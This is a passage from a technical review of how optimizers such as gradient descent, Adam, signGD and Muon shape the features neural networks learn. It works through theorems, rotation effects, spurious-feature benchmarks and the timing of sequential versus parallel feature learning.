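push = ¼ [p₊μ₊ + p₋μ₋ − 2p₀μ₀ + σ(q₊ + q₋ − 2q₀)w̄].

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the upper and lower centres of class +1, μ₀ is the centre of class −1, and w̄ is the neuron's direction. Each p is the share of a cluster that activates the neuron. Each q is the standard normal density at w̄·centre/σ, which is largest when the edge of the neuron's active region passes through the cluster's centre. The last term lies along w̄, so it changes the neuron's length but not its direction.

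When σ = 0.1, a positive neuron pointing along (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees above the horizontal axis, activates on 99.9% of points in the upper cluster, 90.7% of points in the lower cluster, and almost none in the negative cluster. Both positive clusters push the neuron to the right, but the upper one also pushes it up and the lower one pushes it down. The vertical pushes nearly cancel, and the total push is proportional to (0.445, 0.032).

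That push points only about 4 degrees above the horizontal axis, so gradient descent turns the neuron towards the horizontal. The second feature still contributes to the gradient, but 14 times less than the first. SignGD ignores the sizes of the two components and steps along (1, 1), which turns the neuron towards 45 degrees.

Gradient descent and signGD continue to differ as the neuron turns. At 45 degrees, the push points at about 36 degrees, so gradient descent would turn the neuron back towards the axis. Both coordinates of the push are still positive, so signGD keeps the neuron at 45 degrees. In the same way, signGD turns a positive neuron that starts below the axis to −45 degrees.

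Neurons with outer weight −1 behave differently under signGD. Their first coordinate falls at every step. Their second coordinate moves towards zero, overshoots, and comes back, much as in the XOR example. The second coordinate never grows, so these neurons end up pointing along (−1, 0).

With many neurons, the signGD network approaches a multiple of

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2ReLU(−x₁).

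Its boundary is x₁ = −|x₂|/3, which is less bent than the optimal x₁ = −|x₂|/2 but much closer to it than a vertical line is. On this mixture, the bent rule misclassifies about 0.07% of points, 0.55 percentage points less than the linear rule. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained 100 neurons with exact gradients in these settings, Adam was also 0.55 percentage points more accurate than gradient descent.

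### The four theorems

The first two theorems formalise this comparison for any initial neuron directions. The third compares the two rules' accuracy, and the fourth removes the noise so that it can include Adam's memory.

| Theorem | Training method | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient flow | ω ≥ 2, μ/σ ≥ 0.8 | Every neuron approaches (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the boundary is straight |
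| 2 | SignGD | ω ≥ 2, μ/σ from 0.8 to 1.5, tiny initial weights | Positive neurons approach the two diagonals and negative ones approach (−1, 0), so the boundary is bent |
| 3 | None (compares two fixed rules) | ω from 2 to 12, enough separation between clusters | The bent rule has a lower error than the linear rule |
| 4 | Gradient descent, signGD and Adam | No noise, ω from about 1.47 to 2.41, tiny initial weights, unlimited width | All three bend the boundary, gradient descent the least |

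Theorems 1 and 2 assume two input coordinates with equal noise, unlimited data, fixed outer weights and the linear loss. The proof of Theorem 1 tracks the angle between each neuron and the horizontal axis and is meant to show that this angle always shrinks for positive neurons. The proof of Theorem 2 shows that the first coordinate of the push is always positive and that the second always has the same sign as the neuron's second coordinate, so every signGD step is diagonal.

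Theorem 3 allows unequal noise. If κ is the noise variance in the first coordinate divided by that in the second, κ must lie between 1/ω² and 1, and μ must be at least 0.8√κ ω times the standard deviation in the second coordinate. With equal noise, μ/σ must be at least 1.6, above the upper limit of 1.5 in Theorem 2. So for equal noise, there is no mixture where the theorems show both that signGD learns the bent rule and that the rule is more accurate.

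The worked example also falls outside Theorem 2 because its μ/σ is 3. Its ω of 2 meets the theorem's stated condition, ω ≥ 2, but not the proof's assumption that ω ≥ 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

These gaps seem to come from the proofs rather than from the optimizers' behaviour. In the worked example, the gradient formula gives the signs Theorem 2 needs for every neuron direction. At ω = 2.5 and μ/σ = 1.5, where Theorem 2 applies but Theorem 3 does not, a direct calculation gives an error of 2.7% for the bent rule and 3.6% for the linear one.

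### When the noise disappears

Theorem 4 assumes that every example lies exactly at its cluster's centre. This lets Vasudeva and colleagues follow each neuron through every training step, even when β₁ and β₂ are close to 1 and Adam's moving averages weight all past gradients almost equally.

Without noise, gradient descent no longer sends every neuron to the horizontal axis. A positive neuron that starts active on only one positive cluster can keep pointing at that cluster forever, because no points from the other activate it. At ω = 2, about 30% of the positive neurons end up pointing at one of the two positive centres, and the other 70% point along (1, 0).

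SignGD, by contrast, becomes more linear. When both positive clusters fully activate a neuron, their vertical contributions to the gradient cancel exactly, so the neuron's vertical update is zero. As a result, about 41% of the positive neurons end up on the horizontal axis and 59% on the diagonals. Adam splits them in the same proportions, but half of its diagonal neurons end up slightly steeper, along (s, 1) or (s, −1) with s between 0.72 and 1.

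These shares and the neurons' growth rates give a boundary of roughly x₁ = −0.06|x₂| for gradient descent and x₁ = −0.23|x₂| for signGD, compared with x₁ = −0.5|x₂| for the optimal rule. With moderate noise, the coefficients were 0 for gradient descent and −0.33 for signGD. Noise therefore widens the gap between the optimizers, because both positive clusters then activate most positive neurons, but rarely equally often.

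Gradient descent's behaviour changes before the noise reaches zero. At σ = 0.05, the gradient formula implies that a positive neuron starting more than about 45 degrees above the axis settles at around 52 degrees, close to the direction of the upper centre. Theorem 1 has no upper limit on μ/σ, so it cannot be correct as stated for very tight clusters. One step of its proof uses the smallest value of the bell curve on an interval where it needs the largest. The theorem's conclusion still holds for the worked example, where gradient descent always turns a positive neuron towards the axis.

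### Finite samples and realistic losses

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on finite samples with the logistic loss, using full-batch gradients and β₁ = β₂ = 0.9999 for Adam. With 5,000 examples, 1,000 neurons, μ = 0.3 and slightly unequal noise, Adam was 0.32 points more accurate than gradient descent at a similar training loss. Moving the clusters closer together (μ = 0.25) increased the difference to 0.595 points. The difference was 0.20 points with 20 input coordinates, and 0.52 and 0.62 points in two experiments with 100.

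The boundaries looked much like those in the theory, so the result does not depend on unlimited data or the linear loss. But the gain in accuracy is small, because a linear rule already classifies most of this mixture correctly. With batches of 50 examples, as is usual in practice, Adam's boundary was less bent than with full batches, though still more bent than SGD's.

### Images with a misleading patch

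A larger difference appeared when the simple feature was misleading. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. At test time they swapped the colours. The network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of the test images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86%. The SGD network's predictions matched those of a linear classifier on 95.5% of the images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

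Both networks scored above 50%, so even the SGD network used the digits to some extent. The result may also depend on the kind of patch. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) reports a similar test in which the spurious feature was a single pixel, and there SGD did better than Adam.

For MNIST-CIFAR, Vasudeva and colleagues made the digit match the label in 95% or 99% of training images, while the photograph always matched it. They trained an 18-layer network with each optimizer and measured worst-group accuracy in three ways: on a test set with equally many images in each group, on images with the digit blacked out, and after retraining the last layer on balanced data (decoded accuracy).

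| Digit agrees with label | Optimizer | Balanced test | Digit blacked out | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | SGD | 0.8% | 1.7% | 71.0% |
| 95% | Adam | 14.2% | 20.6% | 84.7% |
| 99% | SGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.4% |
| 99% | Adam | 0.2% | 0.4% | 71.4% |

Adam did better in every comparison, but its 14.2% accuracy is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. When the digit and photograph disagreed, the Adam network's output still matched the digit on most images, and on almost all of them at 99% agreement. The clearest gain was in decoded accuracy, which suggests that Adam's hidden layers contained more usable information about the photographs, even though this information had little effect on the outputs. A 34-layer network gave similar results, with decoded accuracy of 82.7% for Adam and 59.3% for SGD at 95% agreement.

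### Boolean features

Vasudeva and colleagues also used the Boolean dataset of Qiu and colleagues, with an 8-coordinate staircase as the core feature and a single coordinate as the spurious one. The two features agreed on 90% of the examples. A three-layer network reached a test accuracy of 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. After the last layer was retrained to predict the core feature, the network's predictions had a correlation with that feature of 0.87 for Adam and 0.51 for SGD. The corresponding correlations for the spurious feature were 0.36 for Adam and 0.78 for SGD.

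The network learned the spurious feature early with both optimizers. With Adam, it then lost most of that feature while learning the core feature, whereas with SGD it kept the spurious feature and learned the core feature only partly. Adam's advantage here therefore comes mainly from what the network learns later in training.

The size of this advantage depends heavily on the initial weights. The figures above come from the initialization that gave the largest difference of the four tested. With PyTorch's default initialization, test accuracy was 97.3% for Adam and 95.6% for SGD, and the core correlations were 0.84 and 0.75, respectively. Making the task harder, with nine core coordinates, widened the accuracy gap again, to 94.2% for Adam and 83.5% for SGD.

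### Four benchmarks with known groups

The last experiments used pretrained networks on four benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CivilComments, which appeared earlier. The other two are CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first. Negation words are the spurious feature because they often appear in contradictions.

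| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| CelebA | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% | 73.0% | 83.7% |

On the two image benchmarks, the differences are smaller than the uncertainty. On these benchmarks, Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates and weight decays for Adam but took their SGD settings from earlier work, which may have given Adam a slight advantage.

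The differences on text are large, but they may not come from richer features. The text networks were transformers, which SGD often trains less effectively than Adam. On CivilComments, average accuracy was almost 11 points lower with SGD, so that network may have learned the whole task less well. MultiNLI is better evidence for richer features, since average accuracy differed by less than 2 points and worst-group accuracy by almost 13.

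### Neurons that never interact

The linear loss makes the main proofs possible, but it removes an important part of training, the interaction between neurons. Every example has the same influence however well the network classifies it, so a neuron's updates don't depend on what the others have learned. Theorems 1 and 2 therefore describe training as if the early alignment phase continued indefinitely.

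With the logistic loss, the examples that a linear rule misclassifies would gradually gain influence. In this mixture, most of them belong to class +1 and lie just left of the vertical boundary, where only the second coordinate can identify them. They could cause a gradient-descent network to bend its boundary later in training, much as Nakkiran and colleagues found that networks first learn a linear rule and then add complexity to it. In the finite-sample experiments, the boundary was still nearly straight when gradient descent reached a training loss similar to Adam's, but the experiments don't show whether it would stay that way with much longer training.

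Knowing that training ends at a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin also doesn't tell us which rule each optimizer learns. Vasudeva and colleagues consider a version of the data with disc-shaped clusters that a line can separate. Both the straight and the bent rule satisfy the conditions there, whether the size of the weights is measured with the norm that suits gradient descent or the one that suits signGD.

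The theorems cover only two coordinates, so they also leave out a possible drawback of sign updates. The last term of the gradient formula lies along the neuron's own direction, which would include any noise coordinates. This term doesn't turn the neuron under gradient descent, but SignGD would convert even a tiny push on a noise weight into a full step, so these weights could grow as fast as the useful ones. The experiments with 100 coordinates do not test this thoroughly, because the extra coordinates had noise of only 0.01, compared with 0.2 and 0.15 in the two useful ones.

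### Rotating the data

Sign updates also depend on the choice of coordinate axes. In the mixture, one axis happens to match the linear feature exactly, and the other matches the slab-like feature. If we rotate the data and the initial weights together, every gradient descent step rotates with them, and so does the final boundary, but this is not guaranteed for Adam.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates to its squaring of each coordinate of the gradient. Squaring and then rotating usually gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Swapping two coordinates or reversing their signs doesn't create this mismatch, so rotating the data by exactly 90 degrees doesn't affect training, but rotating it by almost any other angle does.

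In the worked example, the neuron at (0.96, 0.28) and its mirror image at (0.96, −0.28) receive pushes proportional to (0.445, 0.032) and (0.445, −0.032), so signGD moves them along different diagonals. If we rotate the data and both neurons anticlockwise by 10 degrees, the pushes become proportional to (0.433, 0.109) and (0.444, 0.045). Both pushes now have two positive coordinates, so signGD moves both neurons along (1, 1), and the difference between them starts to disappear.

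In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) use the same three-cluster mixture, network and linear loss, but rotate the data by an angle γ of up to 45 degrees. They prove that, under their conditions, signGD brings every positive neuron to (1, 1) and every negative neuron to (−1, −1), so the boundary is the straight line x₁ = −x₂ whatever the angle. At 45 degrees, gradient descent finds the same line. At smaller angles, signGD's line is worse than gradient descent's, because only gradient descent's line rotates with the data.

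The main condition is

σ/μ ≤ √(π/2) × [½(cω − 2/ω) sin γ − cos γ],

where c is a number between ½ and 1 that depends on ω and μ/σ. The right-hand side must be positive, which requires ω above about 2.7 for a 45-degree rotation and above 20 for a rotation of 5.6 degrees. When ω is 20, the optimal boundary is x₁ ≈ −|x₂|/20, which is almost straight. For small rotations, then, the theorem covers only mixtures where there is little richness to lose.

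DePavia and colleagues' experiments go further than the theorem, using ω = 4.83, μ = 1.15 and σ = 1, with 10,000 examples and 200 neurons. Without rotation, Adam and signGD learned bent boundaries. After a rotation of only 5.6 degrees, both learned a straight boundary close to x₁ = −x₂. The same happened when they added constant terms and trained the outer weights.

A small rotation is enough here because the push on a positive neuron always points within about 7 degrees of the horizontal axis, so the push's second coordinate is small. The sign of that coordinate determines which diagonal the neuron approaches, and the rotation makes the coordinate positive for most neuron directions.

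After the 5.6-degree rotation, the line x₁ = −x₂ is wrong about 3.0% of the time in this mixture, while the straight line that gradient descent finds is wrong about 0.29% of the time, with or without rotation. Even before the rotation, signGD's bent rule was no more accurate than gradient descent's line. Its slope is always a third, which is too steep for this mixture, and it is wrong about 0.33% of the time. Richer features don't guarantee a more accurate rule, because signGD combines the features in proportions that don't depend on ω.

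The collapse also depends on the mixture. At ω = 2, the condition fails for every angle up to 45 degrees. In the worked example, steeper neurons receive pushes much further from the axis. After a 10-degree rotation, a positive neuron at −45 degrees receives a push at about −35 degrees, so signGD keeps it there. Some neurons change sides, but both groups remain and the boundary stays bent. A small rotation therefore does the most damage when the second feature contributes little of the gradient.

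### Can a change of coordinates restore the bend?

DePavia and colleagues propose using gradients to choose the axes. They sample gradients at random weights, average the products of each pair of gradient coordinates, and use the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as new axes for the weights. They run Adam or signGD along those axes. If the data rotate, the axes rotate too, and the authors prove that the learned boundary does the same. The theorem covers deeper networks and any deterministic optimizer that computes its steps from gradients.

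In the experiments, this restored the bent boundary at every angle tested, but only with ε = 3.0 instead of the usual 10⁻⁸. A large ε dominates the square root in Adam's update, so Adam divides each weight's update by nearly the same number and behaves more like gradient descent. With ε = 3.0 and the original axes, Adam learned a nearly straight boundary even on unrotated data. The richer features Adam learns on this mixture therefore depend on both the axes and the amount of rescaling.

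Singh tested the role of separate rescaling in a different problem, recovering a 40-by-40 matrix from a limited number of measurements. The true matrix had rank 3, so the simple solution was also the correct one. As Singh gradually changed Adam from a separate scale for each weight to a single shared scale, the recovery error fell from 0.570 to 0.201, close to the behaviour of gradient descent. Momentum and adaptive step sizes were present throughout, so the separate scales appear to be what weakens the preference for simple solutions.

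The usual axes are not arbitrary in real networks, however. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 significantly worse after a random rotation of its weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) describes how to run such tests without changing the network, by rotating the gradients, letting Adam compute an update, and rotating the update back. The GPT-2 result concerns training performance rather than which features the model learned, but it suggests that ordinary networks have axes that suit Adam. In the coloured-patch images, for instance, the patch and the digit occupy different pixels, so the features line up with separate groups of input weights.

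### Why Adam did not help on the slab data

Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on the slab data relied only on the simplest feature, even with Adam. Their random rotation of the data may explain part of this conflict. In 50 dimensions, a random rotation spreads the linear feature across nearly all the input weights. Early in training, this feature contributes much more to the gradient than any slab does, so it would determine the sign of most gradient coordinates. Adam would then have no separate weight in which to amplify a slab's small contribution. On unrotated data, each slab would have its own weight, as the second coordinate does in the three-cluster mixture. Shah and colleagues did not report how Adam behaves on unrotated slab data, so this explanation remains untested.

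The tasks also differ in that the simplest feature classifies every example correctly in the slab data used for the optimizer comparison, while the second feature reduces the error in the three-cluster mixture. A 7-slab needs six linear pieces, whereas the mixture needs only one bend. The MNIST-CIFAR results of Vasudeva and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of the simple feature matters even without a rotation. When the digit agreed with the label on 99% of the training images instead of 95%, almost all of Adam's advantage on the balanced test disappeared, though its decoded accuracy was still 11 points higher.

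## Is it better to learn features all at once or one after another?

On the three-cluster mixture, Adam learns a second feature because it enlarges the weak part of the gradient. Enlarging weak parts also changes when a network learns each feature. Gradient descent tends to learn strong features before weak ones, while an optimizer called Muon learns them at the same time. Some researchers see learning features together as an advantage, and others think it removes a useful form of simplicity bias.

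### Strong features first

The simplest model of this timing is a two-layer network without the ReLU. It computes f(x) = VUx, where the matrix U holds the incoming weights and V the outer weights, and the output may have several coordinates. This network can represent only linear rules, but its weights follow nonlinear equations during training because U and V are multiplied together.

Suppose the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the network minimises the squared error from small initial weights. Once the weights have lined up with the features, training separates into independent problems, one per feature. A feature here is an input direction paired with the output direction it predicts. Its strength λ measures how strongly the two vary together in the data, and θ measures how strongly the network connects them, so the network has fully learned the feature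 when θ = λ. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the standard equation for gradient flow, up to a change in the unit of time:

dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ).

The factor λ − θ is the remaining error. The factor θ appears because θ is the product of one weight from each layer, and each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Two tiny weights therefore grow slowly at first, however large the error. The solution is

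θ(t) = λ / [1 + (λ/θ₀ − 1)e^(−λt)],

where θ₀ is the starting value.

If two features have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the stronger one reaches half its final size at t = 2.1 and 99% at t = 3.2. At that point the weaker one has reached only 2.4% of its final size, and it doesn't get halfway until t = 6.9. In between, the loss stays close to 0.5, down from 8.5 at the start. The network is then near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although a lower loss is possible. Smaller initial weights lengthen the delay. If both features start at one millionth, the weaker one has reached about 0.01% of its final size when the stronger one reaches 99%.

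This is a kind of simplicity bias, though not the extreme kind, because the network uses one direction before it uses two.

### Equal growth with Muon

Muon treats the gradient of a layer as one matrix. Any matrix is a sum of paired input and output directions, and each pair has a size called its singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, then sets every nonzero singular value of the average to 1, so these pairs all have equal size in the update. Practical versions use a fast approximation of this step. Most of the theory concerns spectral descent, which does the step exactly and uses only the current gradient.

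With spectral descent, both of the weights that make up θ grow at a constant speed until the network has learned the feature. Dragutinović and colleagues show that, from initial weights close to zero,

θ(t) = min(t², λ).

In the example, both features grow equally fast and reach 1 at t = 1. The weaker one is then complete, while the stronger one continues to 4 at t = 2. The weaker feature therefore finishes first, the opposite of the order under gradient descent.

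Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, describe weight growth under Muon as additive rather than multiplicative. A tiny weight grows as fast as a large one, so training has no long plateaus. However, the steps don't shrink near the solution, so the weights oscillate around it unless the learning rate falls. Rhee and colleagues support their account with calculations and experiments rather than full proofs.

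Dragutinović and colleagues prove a similar result for linear attention, a simplified version of the transformer component that combines information from different positions. Gradient flow trains one attention head at a time, while spectral descent trains them all together. They also note that signGD and spectral descent are identical on a linear network whose weight matrices are diagonal. This suggests that Adam also weakens the usual order, although Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes makes this hard to prove in general.

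### A faint pixel and a bright one

Learning the strongest feature first helps if that feature is the right one. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with a single added pixel that also revealed the label. They trained a small convolutional network with SGD, Muon and Adam, choosing the best learning rate for each. Some test images had no added pixel, and in others the digit and the pixel indicated different labels.

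When the pixel was faint, the SGD network relied on the digit for longer than the Muon network and did better on images without a useful pixel. When the pixel was bright, the Muon network did better on those images. This matches the linear theory. A faint pixel is a weak feature, so SGD learns it late, while Muon learns it alongside the digit. A bright pixel is a strong feature, so SGD learns it early.

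Adam behaved more like Muon than SGD. It could do worse than SGD when the pixel was faint, and a brighter pixel harmed it less. The pattern also held when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. All three networks were then almost perfect on images without the pixel, and they differed only when the digit and the pixel conflicted.

With both SGD and Muon, the hidden layers contained both features throughout training, and a linear classifier on the last hidden layer could recover either the digit or the pixel perfectly. The optimizers therefore differed in how strongly the output used each feature, not in whether the network represented it. The SGD network came to use the pixel more over time, but its accuracy on the conflicting images levelled off in a 100-epoch run, ten times the usual length.

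The linear equation explains only part of this result. In the linear example, the network needs both features to reach zero loss, but here either the digit or the pixel is enough to classify the training images. Whichever feature the network learns first can therefore weaken the gradient for the other, as happens when a shortcut suppresses a core feature.

### Rare classes and misleading colours

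The earlier case for Muon comes from data where the strong features are misleading or belong to common classes. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, study a Gaussian mixture with one cluster per class, cluster centres at right angles and unequal class sizes. They train a linear classifier with the squared error. Each class has its own feature, and with gradient descent the rate of learning it is

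μ²p + σ²,

where μ is the distance of the centre from the origin, p is the share of examples in the class and σ² is the noise variance.

In one example, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, with μ = 1 and σ² = 0.125. Gradient descent comes within 5% of the final value after 4.8 units of time for the largest class and 9.2 for the smallest. Spectral descent finishes the smallest class at 0.62 and the largest at 0.80. The units of time are not comparable between the two methods, but the order in which they learn the classes is.

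Vasudeva and colleagues prove that spectral descent's advantage on the rarest class grows until it has fitted that class. The simplified theorem applies only if the class makes up less than about 1.7% of the data, with three classes and this amount of noise. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the proven advantage depends on stopping early.

Experiments with nonlinear networks show a similar early advantage. One experiment used coloured digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. Colour accounted for the strongest directions in the data, and the digit's shape for weaker ones. Muon improved sooner on the mismatched images than two other momentum methods, one that fixes the overall length of each update and one that keeps only the signs of its coordinates. Muon also did better on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when common classes had 20 times as many examples.

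The evidence that Muon outperforms SGD on imbalanced data is fairly consistent, but the evidence that it outperforms Adam is mixed. On MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit agreeing with the label on 95% of the images, Muon stayed ahead of SGD in both worst-group and decoded accuracy, but Adam nearly caught up with Muon by the end. Adam was better than Muon on MultiNLI and about equal on CelebA after longer training. In a small language model, Muon learned rare words faster than either Adam or SGD.

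Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained image networks on ImageNet and language models with up to 354 million weights. Networks trained with Muon performed better on corrupted inputs than those trained with Adam, and their features were more useful for new tasks. Their hidden outputs also spread over more directions. Ruan and colleagues interpret this spread as a sign of richer features, but the next experiment suggests another possibility.

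### Shared structure or memorised pairs

Dragutinović and colleagues built a routing task in which a network can either learn one common rule or memorise many separate mappings. The task has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of four vectors, and the network must turn each number into a target vector that is the same for every destination.

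Each source has its own linear encoder and each destination its own linear decoder. A shared 64-by-64 layer connects them. Each source appears with only two destinations during training, so training covers 14 of the 49 possible pairs. A network that translates all sources into a common code will also handle the other 35 pairs. But the shared layer is large enough for the network to memorise the 14 training pairs instead.

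The networks trained with SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also answered correctly on the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the dimension of the underlying task. The spectral descent network did poorly on the unseen pairs, and its shared layer used many more directions. Here, the extra directions were a sign of memorising rather than better features.

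The growth equation suggests that this happens because a common code receives gradient from every pair that uses it, while a separate mapping receives gradient from only one. Under gradient descent, that difference in rates grows exponentially, so the common code gets far ahead. Both grow at the same speed under spectral descent, so the random initial weights have more influence on which one the network learns.

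A second experiment tested a small transformer with two attention layers on the numbers 1 to 8 arranged in a circle. Each sequence moved around the circle by a fixed skip. After training on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the network trained with SGD predicted sequences with a skip of −2 almost as well as those with a skip of 2. Networks trained with Muon, Adam or AdamW (a version of Adam with different weight decay) did not.

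But SGD's advantage in this task disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced the squared error with the cross-entropy loss that classifiers normally use. It also disappeared when they added layer normalisation or fully connected layers, which are standard parts of a transformer. The most direct evidence that order matters comes from a run with AdamW in which they activated the attention weights gradually. The network then learned the unseen skip better, although the result varied greatly with the learning rate. Changing the order of the training data for Muon did not help.

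### Small batches can restore the order

The linear theory of Muon mostly assumes exact gradients, but in practice each gradient is noisy because it comes from a batch of examples. Jacobs and Burkholz argue that this noise brings back sequential learning.

In their linear model, spectral descent changes θ according to the sign of the error λ − θ. Without noise, the sign is positive for every feature that the network has not finished learning, whether the error is 4 or 1. With noise, the sign is sometimes wrong, and it is wrong more often when the error is small. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the average sign is

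erf((λ − θ) / (s√2)).

With s = 0.5, errors of 4 and 1 give average signs of 1.00 and 0.95, so the two features still grow almost equally. With s = 10, the averages are 0.31 and 0.08, and their ratio is close to the errors' ratio of 4 to 1. Noise therefore restores the information about error size that taking the sign removes. This works even for some noise with infinite variance, because the sign is always between −1 and 1.

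For strong noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, Jacobs and Burkholz derive the approximate equation

dθ/dt = √θ(λ − θ),

again up to a change in the unit of time. It differs from the equation for gradient flow only in having √θ in place of θ. The table applies all three rules to the features with strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.001. Each row has its own unit of time.

| Rule | Stronger feature half learned | Weaker feature half learned | Weaker feature's progress when the stronger reaches 99% |
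|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.1 | 6.9 | 2% |
| Spectral descent, no noise | 1.4 | 0.7 | 100% |
| Spectral descent, strong noise | 0.9 | 1.7 | 83% |

The noise puts the stronger feature first again, but the two still overlap heavily. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that the equation doesn't produce the long delays they see in experiments. They trained a two-layer linear network on a target with five features. Spectral descent learned the features in a clear sequence with one example per batch, and in parallel with all 2,000. They suggest that real batch noise, which is concentrated in a few directions, may explain the difference. In their theory, adding layers also strengthens the order, and as the number of layers grows, the noisy equation approaches the one for two-layer gradient flow.

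Noise can change the final solution as well as the order in which features are learned. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal network to recover a target with five nonzero coefficients out of 100, from only 40 examples. Sign descent on the full dataset fitted the examples using many wrong coefficients, but it recovered the target with single-example batches or added noise. With two layers, the noise helped but did not give exact recovery. Since sign descent is a simplified form of Adam, the same smoothing by noise may help explain why Adam's boundary on the three-cluster mixture was less bent with batches of 50 than with the full dataset.

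Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) independently reach a similar conclusion in *When and How Does Muon Precondition?*. They prove that when noise is equal in all directions and much larger than the gradient, Muon's average update is nearly proportional to the gradient, so on average Muon behaves like SGD with a different learning rate.

They also study a linear model that learns two associations, one common and one rare. A batch without the rare association gives Muon no gradient for it, so equalising the gradient's directions cannot help. The two grow at the same long-run rate only if the batch size exceeds

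log 2 / [−log(1 − p)],

where p is the share of examples with the rare association. For p = 1%, the threshold is about 69 examples. With batches of 32, the common association grows 2.6 times as fast as the rare one.

Momentum counteracts this effect by averaging the noise over many batches. According to Chen and colleagues, a momentum parameter of 0.95 reduces the noise as much as making the batch 39 times larger, provided the weights hardly change over those batches. Jacobs and Burkholz still found sequential learning with momentum in their linear network, but Muon, which uses momentum, may need a smaller batch than spectral descent to show the effect.

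### Effective rank in larger networks

Jacobs and Burkholz then tested whether smaller batches lead to simpler weights in transformers. They measured effective rank, which is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total. A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2, and one with singular values of 4 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.65.

In an image transformer trained on ImageNet with Muon, the effective rank of the matrix that determines how image patches attend to one another rose by roughly 42% as the batch size increased from 256 to 6,144. Larger batches tended to give lower accuracy. The changes were much smaller in a language model with 162 million weights. The table shows the sum of the effective ranks of its layers and its validation accuracy, with a fixed learning rate and with one that increased in proportion to the batch size.

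| Batch size | Total rank, fixed rate | Total rank, scaled rate | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 42,928 | 42,928 | 40.79% | 40.79% |
| 512 | 43,040 | 42,952 | 40.48% | 40.71% |
| 1,024 | 43,182 | 43,048 | 40.18% | 40.78% |

The rank rose by 0.6% with a fixed learning rate and by 0.3% with a scaled one. Both increases are tiny, though larger than the variation between runs. With the scaled rate, accuracy stayed almost the same while the rank rose, so a lower rank did not by itself make the model better.

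Batch noise may not be the only cause of the increase. All the language models trained on the same amount of text, so those with the largest batches made only a quarter as many updates. A network that makes fewer updates may keep more of its random initial weights, and random matrices have a high effective rank. Effective rank also doesn't show which features a network has learned, or whether it learned them in sequence.

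### Whether the dominant feature is the right one

These results suggest that richer features are not always better. Gradient descent gives the dominant feature a head start, which Muon reduces. The head start helps when the dominant feature is the core one, as with the faint pixel, and hurts when that feature is spurious, as with the bright pixel or the coloured digits. This may explain why Adam did better than SGD with a coloured patch in *The Rich and the Simple* but worse with a faint pixel. In the three-cluster mixture, both features are genuine, so there is less reason to want the network to learn only one.

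How much a feature dominates depends on how the data represent it as well as on how well it predicts the label. Making the pixel brighter changed which optimizer did better, even though the pixel predicted the label just as well as before. Choosing an optimizer therefore depends on knowing which features are spurious.

The proofs about the order of learning cover linear networks and linear attention, not ReLU networks trained on clustered data. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026) analyses Muon on a two-layer ReLU network, but it bounds the number of steps needed to fit the training data and does not identify the features the network learns.

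We can still work out the first step of spectral descent on the three-cluster mixture. If a wide network starts with tiny weights in evenly spread directions, the horizontal and vertical parts of the first layer's gradient are its two singular directions. The vertical part is smaller, so spectral descent enlarges it, which favours learning the second feature. Chen and colleagues point out that Muon's update, unlike signGD's, rotates with the data. This advantage should therefore remain under the small rotations that straighten Adam's boundary. But each neuron's update now depends on the gradients of all the others, and we can't tell from the first step alone where the neurons end up.
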